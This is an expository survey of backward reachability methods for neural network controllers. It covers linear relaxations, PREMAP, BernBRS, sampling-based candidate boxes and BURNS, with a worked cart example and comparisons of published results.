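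Each entry of the next state x' depends on the control inputs through the numbers in B. The upper limit on an entry uses the upper line on each input whose number in B is positive and the lower line on each input whose number is negative. The opposite choices give the lower limit, and both limits are linear in x. The formula requires every upper limit to be at or below the top of the target and every lower limit to be at or above the bottom.

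This step needs no optimisation because the engineer can check each side of the target separately. If every allowed control keeps the position in range, and every allowed control keeps the velocity in range, then every allowed control does both. The "exists" test can't be split this way, because one control may give a good position and another a good velocity while none gives both. Rober and colleagues therefore keep the control input as an unknown in their linear programs.

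The formula also includes the limits of the backreachable box, because the lines are valid only inside it. Suppose an engineer computes the neuron's upper line for [−1, 1], which gives r ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, and leaves those limits out. If the goal is [1.1, 2], the test accepts x = 1.8, because the line gives a next state of at least 1.1. But the cart actually moves from 1.8 to 0.9 and misses the goal.

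For the cart's usual target, the lines match the network exactly over the backreachable box, so the formula returns the exact set. When the box is too large for the lines to be tight, Everett and colleagues divide the target into a grid and apply the formula to each cell.

If the lines stay the same, cutting the target leaves the outer set unchanged, because an interval touches the target exactly when it touches one of its parts. The inner set can shrink, because an interval that crosses the cut fits into neither part. With the lines over [−2, 2] and T cut at 0.5, the "for all" test keeps only x = 1 for the lower half and [1.33, 1.5] for the upper half. The engineer therefore has to compute new lines over the smaller backreachable box of each half. For the cart, the neuron is always on in both boxes, and the halves give [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5].

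Everett and colleagues tested the formula on a double integrator, a point whose controller sets its acceleration between −1 and 1 at each step. The network had two hidden layers of five ReLUs. The target contained positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. With a 2 × 2 grid, some cells gave empty sets and the result had clear gaps. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, covered the target much better.

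The control limits keep the backreachable box large even when the target is split into a fine grid. By the system's equations, the box spans 2 in position and 2.5 in velocity for the whole target, and still about 1.06 and 2.03 for one cell of the 16 × 16 grid, although the cell is only about 0.03 wide. The improvement from a finer grid therefore probably comes from neurons that are always on or always off over the smaller box. The algorithm can also split the backreachable box, which tightens the linear bounds without shrinking the target.

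The researchers sampled states from the polytopes and simulated one step, and every sample landed in the target. This check can expose a programming error, but the guarantee comes from their proof that each polytope contains only states that lead to the target.

That proof covers one step back from a box-shaped target. To go back a second step, the engineer needs another box, and it has to lie inside the inner set she has just found. A box around the coasting point's parallelogram would include states that miss the goal. For example, from position 1 and velocity 1, the point moves to position 2, which is inside that box, and then to position 3, which is outside the goal.

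### Choosing the bounds that give the largest set

If a neuron's input x can be negative or positive, the line r ≥ αx is a valid lower bound for every slope α between 0 and 1. The two lower lines in the cart example have slopes 1 and 0. With slope α, the cart's next state is at most (1 − 0.5α)x, so the inner set runs from 1 to 0.75/(1 − 0.5α). It is empty for slopes below 0.5, [1, 1.2] for a slope of 0.75 and [1, 1.5] for a slope of 1.

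Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, search for the slopes that give the inner set the largest volume. Tools that check a network's robustness also adjust these slopes, but to tighten the bound at the worst input in a region.

The method takes a ReLU network, a box of inputs and a flat-sided target. A closed loop with linear dynamics fits this description, because extra neurons can carry the state through the network. For the cart, max(x + 2, 0) equals x + 2 everywhere in D, so

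x' = max(x + 2, 0) − 0.5·max(x, 0) − 2

is a network with two neurons.

The method defines a margin for each side of the target, a number that is zero or more when the output is on the correct side. For the cart, the margins are x' − 0.25 and 0.75 − x'. The method computes a linear lower bound on each margin and keeps the inputs for which all the lower bounds are zero or more. The true margins are at least as large, so all of these inputs lead to the target. Using linear upper bounds instead gives an outer set.

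Zhang and colleagues illustrate PREMAP, the successor to this method, with a network that takes a position in a square, [0, 2] in each direction, and returns a score for each of four parking lots, one per quadrant. The target is that the first lot gets the highest score, which happens when both coordinates are between 0 and 1. For the first lot's margin over the third, the inner set requires 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 ≥ 0 and the outer set requires −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 ≥ 0. Along the left edge, where x₁ = 0, the inner set therefore reaches a height of at most 0.63 and the outer set at most 1.18, while the true boundary is at 1.

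The method estimates the volume by sampling points and counting how many lie inside. A small change in slope often leaves this count unchanged, so the count alone cannot guide a step-by-step search. For the cart, the count is zero for every slope below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth score that also rises when a point comes closer to satisfying the conditions. Increasing the cart's slope always raises this score, so the search moves towards α = 1 even while the inner set is empty. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor sample only leads to a smaller set and cannot break the guarantee.

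A single polytope seldom approximates the whole preimage well, so the method splits the input region and computes a polytope for each piece. At each step, it splits the piece whose polytope misses the most preimage volume, as estimated from samples. The union of the polytopes always lies inside the preimage, so the engineer can stop at any time.

The method can split a region by halving the range of one input, or by separating the inputs that turn a chosen neuron on from those that turn it off. After a neuron split, that neuron has no relaxation error in either part. For a neuron in a deep layer, the boundary between the two parts is usually not straight, so the method approximates it using linear bounds on the neuron's input. For the cart, a cut at 0 is both an input split and a neuron split.

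Halving each of d inputs produces 2^d pieces. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider input splits adequate for problems with few inputs, such as many control tasks, and introduce neuron splits for problems with many. They split on the neuron that divides the sampled inputs most evenly.

With new rules for choosing which input to split, PREMAP reaches the same precision as the earlier method in 49.7% of the time on average. It also adds a penalty that accounts for which side of a neuron split an input lies on, similar to INVPROP's penalty for missing the target. This penalty improved precision by up to 58.6% on a task with images of handwritten digits. Both figures compare PREMAP with versions of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe PREMAP's performance on neural network controllers as competitive with INVPROP's.

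### Proving how much of a region reaches the goal

The polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up to the volume of the inner set. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that at least a given share of an input region leads to the target. In the parking example, such a proof could show that the network assigns at least 90% of the first lot's area to the first lot. An ordinary robustness check requires the correct assignment everywhere in the lot, so it fails if the network misclassifies even one corner.

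In the cart example, every state in the starting region [0.5, 1.5] reaches T. The inner set [1, 1.5] covers half of that region, so it proves any claimed share up to 50%. To prove 90%, the algorithm has to refine the set, and one cut at 0 is enough to prove 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outer set cannot prove such a claim, because it includes states that miss the target. It can still disprove one. For example, the cart's outer set covers 29.2% of D, so the claim that at least 30% of D leads to T is false.

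Sampling only decides where the algorithm splits, and the guarantees about shares do not depend on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their verification algorithm is sound and complete, which means that it always reaches an answer and the answer is correct. This can take very long for a network with many on-off patterns.

### Inner and outer sets from one run

PREMAP computes inner and outer sets in separate runs, while BernBRS computes both in one run. BernBRS uses polynomials in place of ReLUs, and Albool and Shoukry write these polynomials in Bernstein form, which describes a curve over an interval by a list of coefficients. The curve always stays between the smallest and largest coefficients, so the algorithm can bound it without searching for its highest and lowest points.

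For example, z² on [0, 1] has the coefficients 0, 0 and 1 at the points 0, 0.5 and 1. BernBRS encloses the curve between two parallel lines with the same slope as the line through the curve's end points, which is 1 here. Subtracting z from the coefficients at the three points leaves 0, −0.5 and 0, so z² lies between z − 0.5 and z. The lower line is lower than necessary, because z² is never more than 0.25 below z. Computing the coefficients separately for [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives the tight lower line z − 0.25. BernBRS does this for every neuron.

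Halving a neuron's interval reduces the distance between its two lines by a factor of about four. Splitting at 0 removes a ReLU's error, but a curved polynomial keeps a small error after every split.

BernBRS works back through the layers and combines the lines into an upper and a lower bound for each side of the target. The two bounds have the same slope and differ only by a constant, which Albool and Shoukry call the gap. Each side of the target is written as a quantity that must not exceed a limit. A state is in the inner set if the upper bound stays within the limit on every side, and in the outer set if the lower bound does. PREMAP's margins must be large instead of small, so its inner sets come from lower bounds.

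Parallel lines keep the calculation simple, but they can remove states from the inner set. If the cart's neuron had the parallel bounds 0.5x ≤ r ≤ 0.5x + 1, the next state would lie between 0.75x − 0.5 and 0.75x. The inner set would be the single state x = 1, and the outer set would be [0.33, 1.67]. The next-state bounds are 0.5 apart, which is the length of T, so any larger gap would leave the inner set empty.

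The gap is a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes the distance between its bounding lines multiplied by its effect on the output. BernBRS estimates how much each possible split would reduce this sum and chooses the one with the largest reduction. Splitting the input tends to reduce it more when there are few inputs, and splitting neurons when there are many.

When a network has many inputs, halving a neuron's interval is inefficient because most points in the input region give the neuron a value close to its mean. For a typical first-layer neuron with 1,024 inputs, all but about 0.006% of the region gives values within four standard deviations of the mean, and those values cover only about 9% of the possible range. BernBRS cuts off the two tails, which shrinks the interval about elevenfold. It cuts several neurons at once and nests the cuts, so p neurons produce at most 2p + 1 pieces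 instead of 3^p.

### How much BernBRS certifies

Albool and Shoukry measure tightness with two ratios. The inner ratio is the volume of the inner set divided by that of the true set, and the outer ratio is the volume of the true set divided by that of the outer set. Both equal 1 for an exact result. The cart's inner set [1, 1.5] has an inner ratio of 0.5, and its outer set [0.5, 1.67] has an outer ratio of 0.86.

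On some random networks with two inputs, the inner ratio was at least 0.97 and the outer ratio at least 0.98. The median inner ratio was lower for wider or deeper networks, but both ratios returned to 0.90 with a budget of 32,000 pieces.

Larger tests used image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The input region was a small box around a test image. The target was a margin for the correct label above its median over the box, so about half of each box led to the target. Albool and Shoukry trained two kinds of network. The first kind has only increasing activations with limited slopes. The second kind was trained to classify images correctly even under the worst-case bounds around each training image.

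The table gives the mean inner and outer ratios over three images. The networks in the width columns have four hidden layers, and those in the depth columns have 100 neurons per layer. The boxes in the depth columns are about a third smaller in each direction.

| Data and network | Width 100 | Width 500 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network 1 | 0.634, 0.715 | 0.482, 0.625 | 0.845, 0.851 | 0.743, 0.790 |
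| MNIST, network 2 | 0.700, 0.829 | 0.141, 0.548 | 0.838, 0.904 | 0.798, 0.881 |
| GTSRB, network 1 | 0.429, 0.672 | 0.372, 0.642 | 0.731, 0.839 | 0.607, 0.754 |
| GTSRB, network 2 | 0.161, 0.575 | 0.060, 0.538 | 0.454, 0.677 | 0.384, 0.652 |
| CIFAR-10, network 1 | 0.649, 0.741 | 0.476, 0.681 | 0.800, 0.852 | 0.766, 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10, network 2 | 0.246, 0.572 | 0.018, 0.508 | 0.430, 0.655 | 0.452, 0.647 |

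An outer ratio of 0.5 is poor in this test because the true set fills about half of the box, so a tool that returned the whole box as its outer set would also score about 0.5. For the wide CIFAR-10 network 2, BernBRS certified that about 1% of the box reaches the target, ruled out less than 2%, and left the rest undecided. For MNIST network 1 with two layers, it certified about 42% and ruled out about 41%. No run took more than 176 seconds.

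As a baseline, Albool and Shoukry adapted the method of Rober and colleagues, which uses CROWN bounds and splits only the inputs. They rewrote it for polynomial neurons and added an inner set. With about the same computing time, the baseline had an inner ratio of 0 in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them.

The number of inputs probably explains much of this failure. The baseline split some MNIST boxes into 8,192 pieces, which takes 13 rounds of halving. If it split them evenly, each piece kept its full width in at least 771 of the 784 inputs, so the bounds hardly improved.

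The comparison therefore shows that splitting only the inputs fails on images, but not that BernBRS is better than INVPROP or PREMAP, which also splits neurons. Albool and Shoukry left out INVPROP and PREMAP because the published versions of these methods handle ReLU networks, not polynomial ones. A test on ReLU and polynomial networks trained for the same task would be more informative.

### Proofs about a stand-in network

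In two further experiments, BernBRS certified a simpler system instead of the one of interest. For the running robot HalfCheetah, Albool and Shoukry trained a controller with one hidden layer of 128 polynomial neurons and combined it with the linearised dynamics. They represented twenty time steps, or one second, as a single 40-layer network. Neurons with linear polynomials carry the state from layer to layer without relaxation error. The target is a forward tilt of at least 1 radian, so the inner set contains states from which the linearised robot surely tips over.

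The combined network matches the linearised loop exactly if the controller's commands never exceed the motors' limits. In tests the two agreed almost perfectly, but some states in the linearised loop reached values of about a million. Joint angles and speeds cannot be that large, so some of the long-horizon results probably describe only the model. In one of the five falls, the path used for the linearisation also drifted from the recorded one by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box of starting states. The researchers used simulator runs to test the link between the model and the simulated robot, but these runs do not prove it.

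The other experiment used TinyBERT, a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry trained a polynomial "student" network to imitate TinyBERT's last block and classifier, and the two models gave the same answer on 99.2% of the test sentences. They then took 43 sentences that both models classified correctly and let the 312 numbers that represent one word in each sentence vary within a box. The student surely keeps the correct label for every point in the inner set.

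The boxes contained 6,321 representations of real words. BernBRS certified 6,320 of them on the student and left one undecided, while TinyBERT kept the label for all 6,321. For example, one review stayed positive when "ruthless" replaced "brutal". The proof keeps the representations of the other words fixed, but in TinyBERT a new word also changes those of its neighbours. For these words, running TinyBERT gives the answer directly. The certificate also covers the values in between, which correspond to no word, but for those values it applies only to the student.

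## How do methods that propose a set and then check it work?

The methods in the previous section derive an inner set from bounds on the network. An engineer can also guess a set by any method, then use forward analysis to check whether it is right.

### The forward check

Let C be a candidate, a set of states that may or may not all lead to the goal T. A sound forward analysis computes a set REACH(C) that contains every state the system can reach in one step from C. If REACH(C) lies inside T, every state in C leads to T, so C is an inner set, regardless of how it was chosen.

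For the cart, the check accepts the candidate [1, 1.4] because the lines 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x put the next state between 0.25 and 0.7, which is inside T = [0.25, 0.75]. It rejects [0.4, 1.4] because the lines allow next states from −0.2 to 0.7. This rejection is correct, since the cart moves from 0.4 to 0.2, which is outside T.

A rejection does not prove that a candidate contains a bad state. With the same lines, the check rejects [0.6, 1.4], although the cart reaches T from every state in it. The lines are loose because they have to hold over the whole domain [−2, 2]. A forward analysis only needs bounds that hold over the candidate. The neuron is on throughout [0.6, 1.4], so lines computed for that interval have no error, and the check accepts it. The "for all" test cannot do this in a single pass, because its lines must be computed before the inner set is known.

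A crude forward method can reject a good candidate. The simplest one bounds the position and the control separately. From [1, 1.4] the control lies between −0.7 and −0.5, so this method puts the next state between 0.3 and 0.9 and rejects the candidate. This range is too wide because the method ignores that a cart farther from the line gets a larger correction. The engineer can then cut the candidate C into pieces and check each one. If every piece passes, C is an inner set. For the cart, the same method takes the pieces [1, 1.2], [1.2, 1.3] and [1.3, 1.4] to [0.4, 0.7], [0.55, 0.7] and [0.6, 0.75], so all three pass.

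REACH(C) must also cover every admissible disturbance. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, the candidate [1, 1.4] leads to [0.4, 0.8] and fails, while [1, 1.3] leads to [0.4, 0.75] and passes. A candidate that passes lies inside the must-reach set.

### Searching inside the outer set

Akinwande and colleagues look for the largest set that passes the forward check and lies inside an outer set for the same goal. This restriction excludes no valid candidate, because the outer set contains every state in the operating domain from which some disturbance leads to the goal, and so every state from which all disturbances do. For the cart, a candidate that extends outside [0.5, 1.67] contains a state from which the cart misses T, so a sound check would reject it. Searching only inside this interval reduces the length of the search region from 4 to 1.17.

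*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* outlines three ways to find a candidate set, which are golden section search, iterative convex hull and largest empty box. A later paper proposes them under the names SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN.

SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides. It multiplies the half-width in each state variable by a factor between 0 and 1, runs the forward check on the smaller box, and searches for the passing factors that give the largest volume. For the cart, the outer set has its centre at 1.08 and a half-width of 0.58. The largest factor that passes is 0.71, which gives [0.67, 1.5]. This interval is longer than the [1, 1.5] that the lines over the whole domain gave, but it misses the states from 0.5 to 0.67 because its centre is fixed. For the loop x' = |x|, SHARP finds no set, because every shrunken copy of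 the tightest outer interval, [−0.75, 0.75], contains 0, where the system stays forever.

Each trial in SHARP needs a forward analysis, so fewer trials mean less computation. Akinwande and colleagues chose a search modelled on golden-section search, which they say typically needs fewer checks than repeatedly halving the range. But for one factor and a yes-or-no check, halving is faster, narrowing the range a thousandfold in 10 checks, compared with 15 for golden section.

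CRISP replaces most of the forward analyses with samples. It spreads sample states evenly over the outer set and marks a sample as good if all its possible successors lie in the goal. It then fits the largest box it can inside the convex hull of the good samples. Suppose the samples for the cart are 0.55, 0.65, ..., 1.65. The good ones run from 0.55 to 1.45, so the candidate is [0.55, 1.45]. Its next states are [0.275, 0.725], and a single forward check accepts the candidate.

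CLEAN looks for the largest box that lies inside the outer set and contains no bad samples, which lets it handle sets with gaps or holes. For every bad sample, the program must select a state variable along which the box excludes that sample. This requires binary variables, whose number grows with the number of bad samples and state variables.

Neither box is certified as an inner set until it passes the forward check, because the samples don't test the states between them. CRISP's box can contain a gap, as the sampled box for x' = |x| did. CLEAN's box tends to contain bad states that no sample hit, because the search extends the box until it meets a bad sample or the edge of the outer set. With the cart's twelve samples, the box extends from 0.5 almost to the first bad sample at 1.55. The cart misses T from 1.54, so the check rejects the box. CRISP avoids this problem when the true set is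 convex, because the hull of good samples then contains only good states. The check can still reject CRISP's box if the forward analysis is loose.

The FITS algorithm runs CRISP or CLEAN in a loop. If the check rejects a candidate, FITS treats the rejected box as the new outer set, draws new samples inside it and tries again, up to ten times in the experiments. If no candidate passes, it returns the empty set. Akinwande and colleagues suggest trimming a candidate until samples from it contain no bad states before running the forward check. From the second round on, the search can lose valid states because a rejected box may not contain all of them. This can make the result smaller but not wrong, since any nonempty set FITS returns has passed the check.

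In their experiments, CRISP and CLEAN maximise the sum of the box's half-widths instead of its volume, because maximising volume takes more computation. This can produce a box with less volume than the largest one that fits. For the coasting point with the square goal from −1 to 1, any centred box whose half-widths add up to 1 fits inside the true set. These include a box with half-widths of 0.5 and 0.5, which has area 1, and a box with half-widths of 1 and 0, which is a line with no area.

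### BURNS: the distance to the nearest failure

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2025) combines the search and the check in one optimisation problem, an idea taken from tests of image classifiers. To show that a network reliably recognises a photograph of a cat, a researcher can find the nearest image that the network labels as something else. Every image closer than that is still labelled "cat".

BURNS does the same with states, in three steps:

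1. It draws states from a domain, simulates each one, and picks a state c that ends in the goal after t steps.
2. It finds the state nearest to c from which the system can end up outside the goal.
3. It keeps all the states closer to c than that one.

If distance is measured as the largest difference in any state variable, the result is a box with equal sides around c. Repeating the steps from other centres gives more boxes, and their union is the inner set.

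For the cart, the nearest failure to the centre 0.8 is at 0.5, a distance of 0.3, so the box is [0.5, 1.1]. The nearest failure to the centre 1.2 is at 1.5, so its box is [0.9, 1.5]. Together the two boxes cover the exact set.

Step 2 is a mixed-integer linear program that encodes the network exactly and bounds the dynamics, as Rober and colleagues do for over-approximate sets. Extra binary variables encode the condition that the final state violates at least one of the constraints that define the goal set.

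The bounds on the dynamics allow several next states, including the real one, so the model can leave the goal from every state from which the real system does. The nearest failure in the model is therefore no farther from c than the nearest real failure, and the box may be too small but never too large. If BURNS used the cart's lines over [−2, 2], the nearest failure to 1.2 would be at 1, and the box would be [1, 1.4]. A box centered at 0.8 would shrink to a point, because the lines allow a next state of 0.1 from 0.8 itself.

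Sidrane and Tumova state as a lemma that the goal's backward reachable set under the relaxed dynamics lies inside the true one. This holds if the set contains only states from which *every* allowed next state lies in the goal, but not if it contains all states from which *some* allowed next state does. Under the second reading, the cart's relaxed loop gives [0.5, 1.67], which is larger than the true set. Their definition is written for systems with one successor per state, so it does not distinguish the two readings. Their proof also restricts the dynamics to the true set from the start, which makes the inclusion automatic. The optimisation problem still uses the correct reading, because it looks for any allowed next state outside the goal.

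The program also has to consider every failure near c. If it searches too small a domain, it can overlook a failure just outside. Suppose the cart's goal were [0.25, 1.2]. From the centre 1.8, the nearest failure inside the domain [−2, 2] is at 0.5, a distance of 1.3, so the box is [0.5, 3.1]. But this box contains 3, and from there the cart moves to 1.5 and misses the goal. The engineer has to cut the box off at the edge of the domain. Sidrane and Tumova choose the domain from simulations and enlarge it if it turns out not to contain the backward sets.

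Sidrane and Tumova assume that the solver finishes. If it runs out of time, the engineer has to use the bound it has proved, as she does for outer sets. Suppose it stops early for the centre 1.2 and the usual goal, having found a failure at 1.7 and proved that none is closer than 0.1 to the centre. The safe box is then [1.1, 1.3]. A box reaching 1.7 would include 1.6, from which the cart moves to 0.8 and misses the goal.

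### The example with two state variables

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot that moves in a plane at constant speed. A ReLU network with three layers of 10 neurons sets its heading. The goal is a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high, and they computed inner sets for one to seven steps back, with 5, 15 or 25 boxes per step. They estimated from 10,000 random samples per step how much of the true set the boxes cover:

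| Boxes per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | All steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 15% | 67% | 23% | 32% | 28% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 89% | 81% | 75% | 84% | 68% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 93% | 90% | 81% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

The inclusion does not depend on the coverage figures, which are estimates. Each program contains a copy of the network and the dynamics for every step. The seventh step took more than half of the total time.

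They then checked two square starting regions. A starting state may reach the goal at any of the seven steps, so they tested whether the boxes for all the steps together cover each region. The test uses another mixed-integer program to search for a starting state outside every box, and it took less than 0.1 seconds. Unlike the backward test of Akinwande and colleagues, it can accept a region that the boxes for no single step cover.

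One starting region passed with 15 and 25 boxes per step but not with 5. The robot and its controller were the same in all three runs, so the failure with 5 boxes came from the gaps between the boxes. The other region failed every time. A figure caption calls it "unsafe", but the failed check does not prove that the robot would miss the goal from any point in that region.

### Are BURNS's sets certified?

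Akinwande and colleagues call their own inner sets certified, but write that BURNS's sets "are not certified" but "assumed to be certified by construction". The two guarantees are closer than this wording suggests. BURNS's program proves that the model cannot leave the goal from any state closer than a certain distance, and the forward check proves the same for any state in a given box. If the goal is a box and both use the same model, both methods solve the same problem.

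The forward check tests the finished set separately from the search that produced it. It would expose a programming error in the search, a box that extends beyond the domain, or a distance taken from an unfinished solver run. An engineer could also run it on BURNS's boxes, and both kinds of set would then have the same standing.

### Results on three systems

Akinwande and colleagues compared the methods on the three systems from their outer-set tests. TORA and Unicycle have four state variables and Attitude has six. They implemented BURNS themselves from the description in its paper, so the times and failures below are for that version. All the sets contain states that reach the goal after five steps. For BURNS and SHARP, they report the best of ten attempts.

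The volumes are in units of 10⁻⁴. In these units, the goal's volume is 1,600 for TORA and 10,000 for each of the other two systems.

| System and network | BURNS: time, volume | SHARP: time, volume | CRISP: time, volume | CLEAN: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 32.6 s, 6.35 | 6.6 s, 0.185 | 8.5 s, 3.82 | 6.8 s, 0.024 |
| TORA, medium | 32.6 s, 6.35 | 6.7 s, 0.185 | 8.8 s, 3.82 | 6.8 s, 0.024 |
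| TORA, large | 65.9 s, 4.70 | 10.8 s, 0.766 | 14.2 s, 3.84 | 10.3 s, 0.024 |
| Unicycle, small | 606 s, none | 158 s, 58.8 | 137 s, 194 | 50 s, 167 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,524 s, none | 126 s, 58.9 | 117 s, 343 | 36 s, 147 |
| Unicycle, large | 1,001 s, none | 219 s, 58.5 | 191 s, 85.9 | 73 s, 161 |
| Attitude, small | 558 s, none | 18,041 s, 1.31 | 5,297 s, 6.86 | 13,828 s, 4.05 |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 18,528 s, 1.31 | 5,724 s, 6.68 | 14,280 s, 4.47 |
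| Attitude, large | failed | 17,834 s, 1.31 | 5,401 s, 6.83 | 13,455 s, 4.05 |

On TORA, BURNS found the largest sets, with 1.2 to 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, and took about four times as long. The entries for BURNS on the small and medium networks are identical, down to the hundredth of a second in the running time, so one of them may be a copying error.

On Unicycle, BURNS ran for 10 to 25 minutes and returned only sets with zero volume. Either loose bounds on the dynamics or an unfinished solver run could explain this. With loose bounds, the model may reach states outside the goal even from the centre of the box, as in the cart example with centre 0.8. The solver was limited to 600 seconds per call. If it had proved only that the nearest failure is at a distance of at least 0 when it stopped, the safe box would be a single point.

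On Attitude, the difficulty was finding any centre. BURNS draws its samples from the whole operating domain, which has a volume of about 593,000, and Akinwande and colleagues ran out of memory beyond 50 million samples. CRISP's certified set has a volume of about 0.0007, so 50 million random samples would hit a set of that size 0.06 times on average. The true set is larger, but evidently not large enough to make good samples common. BURNS could also draw its samples from an outer set, which would remove much of this disadvantage without changing its proof.

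CRISP gave the largest certified set in five of the six harder cases, and CLEAN did so for the large Unicycle network. Computation time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On Attitude, which has six, CRISP took about an hour and a half, CLEAN almost four hours and SHARP five hours. CRISP's set for Attitude has less than 0.07% of the goal's volume, but in six dimensions a box of that volume with equal sides is still 0.3 wide in each variable, while the goal is 1 wide.

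DRiPy's outer volumes on the same systems don't show how tight these inner sets are, because DRiPy started from the region to be avoided rather than from the goal. The goal is about six times larger than that region for TORA and more than 2,000 times larger for Attitude.

### Compared with linear bounds

| | Linear bounds | SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN | BURNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the inner set | polytopes with slanted sides, one per piece of the region | one box | union of boxes with equal sides |
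| Region over which the bounds must hold | the whole piece, before the set is known | the candidate, for the final check | the operating domain |
| Main cost | splitting the region or the neurons | forward analyses, and samples for CRISP and CLEAN | one mixed-integer program per box |
| Largest tests | image classifiers with hundreds of inputs | six state variables, nonlinear dynamics | four state variables, nonlinear dynamics |
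| What proves the set | inequalities that hold at every state in it | a forward analysis of the finished box | a proven distance to the nearest failure |

Boxes are easy to check and to use as the next target, but they fit slanted sets badly. The largest box inside the coasting point's parallelogram has a quarter of its area. For a system made of three such points, which has six state variables, the largest box has (1/4)³ of the set's volume, or less than 2%. This probably explains some of the small volumes on Attitude. BURNS can fill more of a slanted set by placing many boxes, but it needs one program for each. Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) instead use constrained zonotopes, which are flat-sided sets that can slant. In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, they represent a ReLU network as a union of these sets, use it to compute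 inner sets for systems with nonlinear dynamics, and then choose a sequence of controls that reaches the goal.

The tests in the table differ in difficulty. PREMAP and BernBRS handle far more inputs, but mostly for a network alone or one combined with linear dynamics. The formula from Everett and colleagues also requires linear dynamics. With nonlinear dynamics, the forward check can use any existing forward tool, which is the main reason to propose a set and then check it.

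When linear bounds are too loose, they return an empty set, and the engineer splits the region and tries again. A method that proposes a set and checks it can fail in two ways, because the search may find no good candidate or the forward analysis may reject a good one. The engineer can also combine the two approaches. For the cart, linear bounds over [−2, 2] give the inner set [1, 1.5]. She can then propose a longer interval, such as [0.6, 1.5], and check it with a forward analysis that uses new linear bounds. The check passes because the next states, [0.3, 0.75], lie inside the target.

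## What happens to each guarantee over several time steps?

To go back more than one step, an engineer can use each computed set as the target for the next step. Each set is usually an approximation, so she has to know whether the next one will be the same kind of approximation, over or under.

### Chaining approximations

Write pre(S) for the states of D whose next state lies in S, so that B₂ = pre(B₁). Enlarging S can only add states to pre(S), because a state that lands in S also lands in any larger set. This is enough to prove both cases:

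- If O₁ contains B₁, then pre(O₁) contains pre(B₁) = B₂. An outer set of pre(O₁) therefore contains B₂.
- If I₁ lies inside B₁, then pre(I₁) lies inside B₂, and so does an inner set of pre(I₁).

Repeating the argument covers any number of steps. It also works under disturbances, for both may-reach and must-reach sets, because enlarging the target never removes a state from which some disturbance (may-reach) or every disturbance (must-reach) leads into it.

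Mixing the two kinds of set guarantees neither safety nor reaching the goal. Suppose T is an obstacle and the engineer computes the predecessors of the cart's inner set [1, 1.5]. The only predecessor in the domain is 2, so she might conclude that 1.5 is safe for two steps. But from 1.5 the cart moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375, inside the obstacle. Now suppose T is a goal and she starts from the loose outer set [0.25, 1.67]. Its exact predecessors are [0.5, 2], which include 0.6. From 0.6 the cart moves to 0.3 and then to 0.15, so after two steps it is outside the goal.

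### Growth and erosion

With the relaxation 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x in every step, the cart's sets are as follows.

| Steps back | Inner set | Exact set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.67] |
| 2 | only 2 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 3 | empty | only 2 | only 2 |

The two-step outer set is exact only because the domain ends at 2 and cuts off the excess. The domain limit does not help the inner set. To pass the "for all" test for the target [1, 1.5], a state needs 0.75x − 0.5 ≥ 1, so x ≥ 2. One step further back, the inner set is empty, and so are the inner sets for all earlier steps, because no state can lead into an empty set.

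Approximating the sets with a fixed shape, such as an upright box, causes further losses when there are several state variables. Consider a point in the plane that turns by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and let the target be the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, with area 4. The exact one-step set is the same square standing on its corner, and the exact two-step set is the original square again, because the target has turned by 90 degrees in total. If we replace each set with the smallest upright box around it before computing the next, the area doubles at each step, to 8 and then 16. If we use the largest upright box inside each set instead, the area halves at each step, to 2 and then 1. After eight steps, the exact set still has an area of 4, while the outer box has an area of 1,024 and the inner box has an area of 1/64.

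A symbolic analysis avoids this loss by putting both steps into one problem and computing a box only at the end, whereas a concrete analysis computes each step from the previous step's box. The symbolic analysis would return the original square as the two-step outer set. An engineer can likewise check a candidate inner set by following it forward through both steps at once, and the original square would pass.

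Rober and colleagues compared the two approaches on the double integrator, a point whose controller sets its acceleration. At the last step, their one-step-at-a-time algorithm returned an outer set 25.5 times as large as the box around the true set. Their recommended algorithm, which includes the constraints from all the later steps, reduced this to 5.68 times. A slower algorithm, which also includes those constraints but computes the one-step sets first and then refines them, reduced it to 3.97 times. The recommended algorithm took about 0.84 seconds, no longer than the one-step-at-a-time algorithm, because the dynamics are linear and the linear programs are fast.

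Encoding several steps together does not reduce the error for the cart. The cart has only one state variable, so representing its sets as boxes adds no error, and all the error comes from the two straight lines. Splitting the domain at 0 removes that error and gives the exact sets at every step.

On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues still had some error with 100 × 100 pieces. They explain that a run can pass through the outer boxes on its way to the target without passing through the true sets. In their algorithm, splitting tightens the network's bounds only for the earliest step in each program. The bounds for the later steps hold over a whole box, so they stay loose even with finer splitting.

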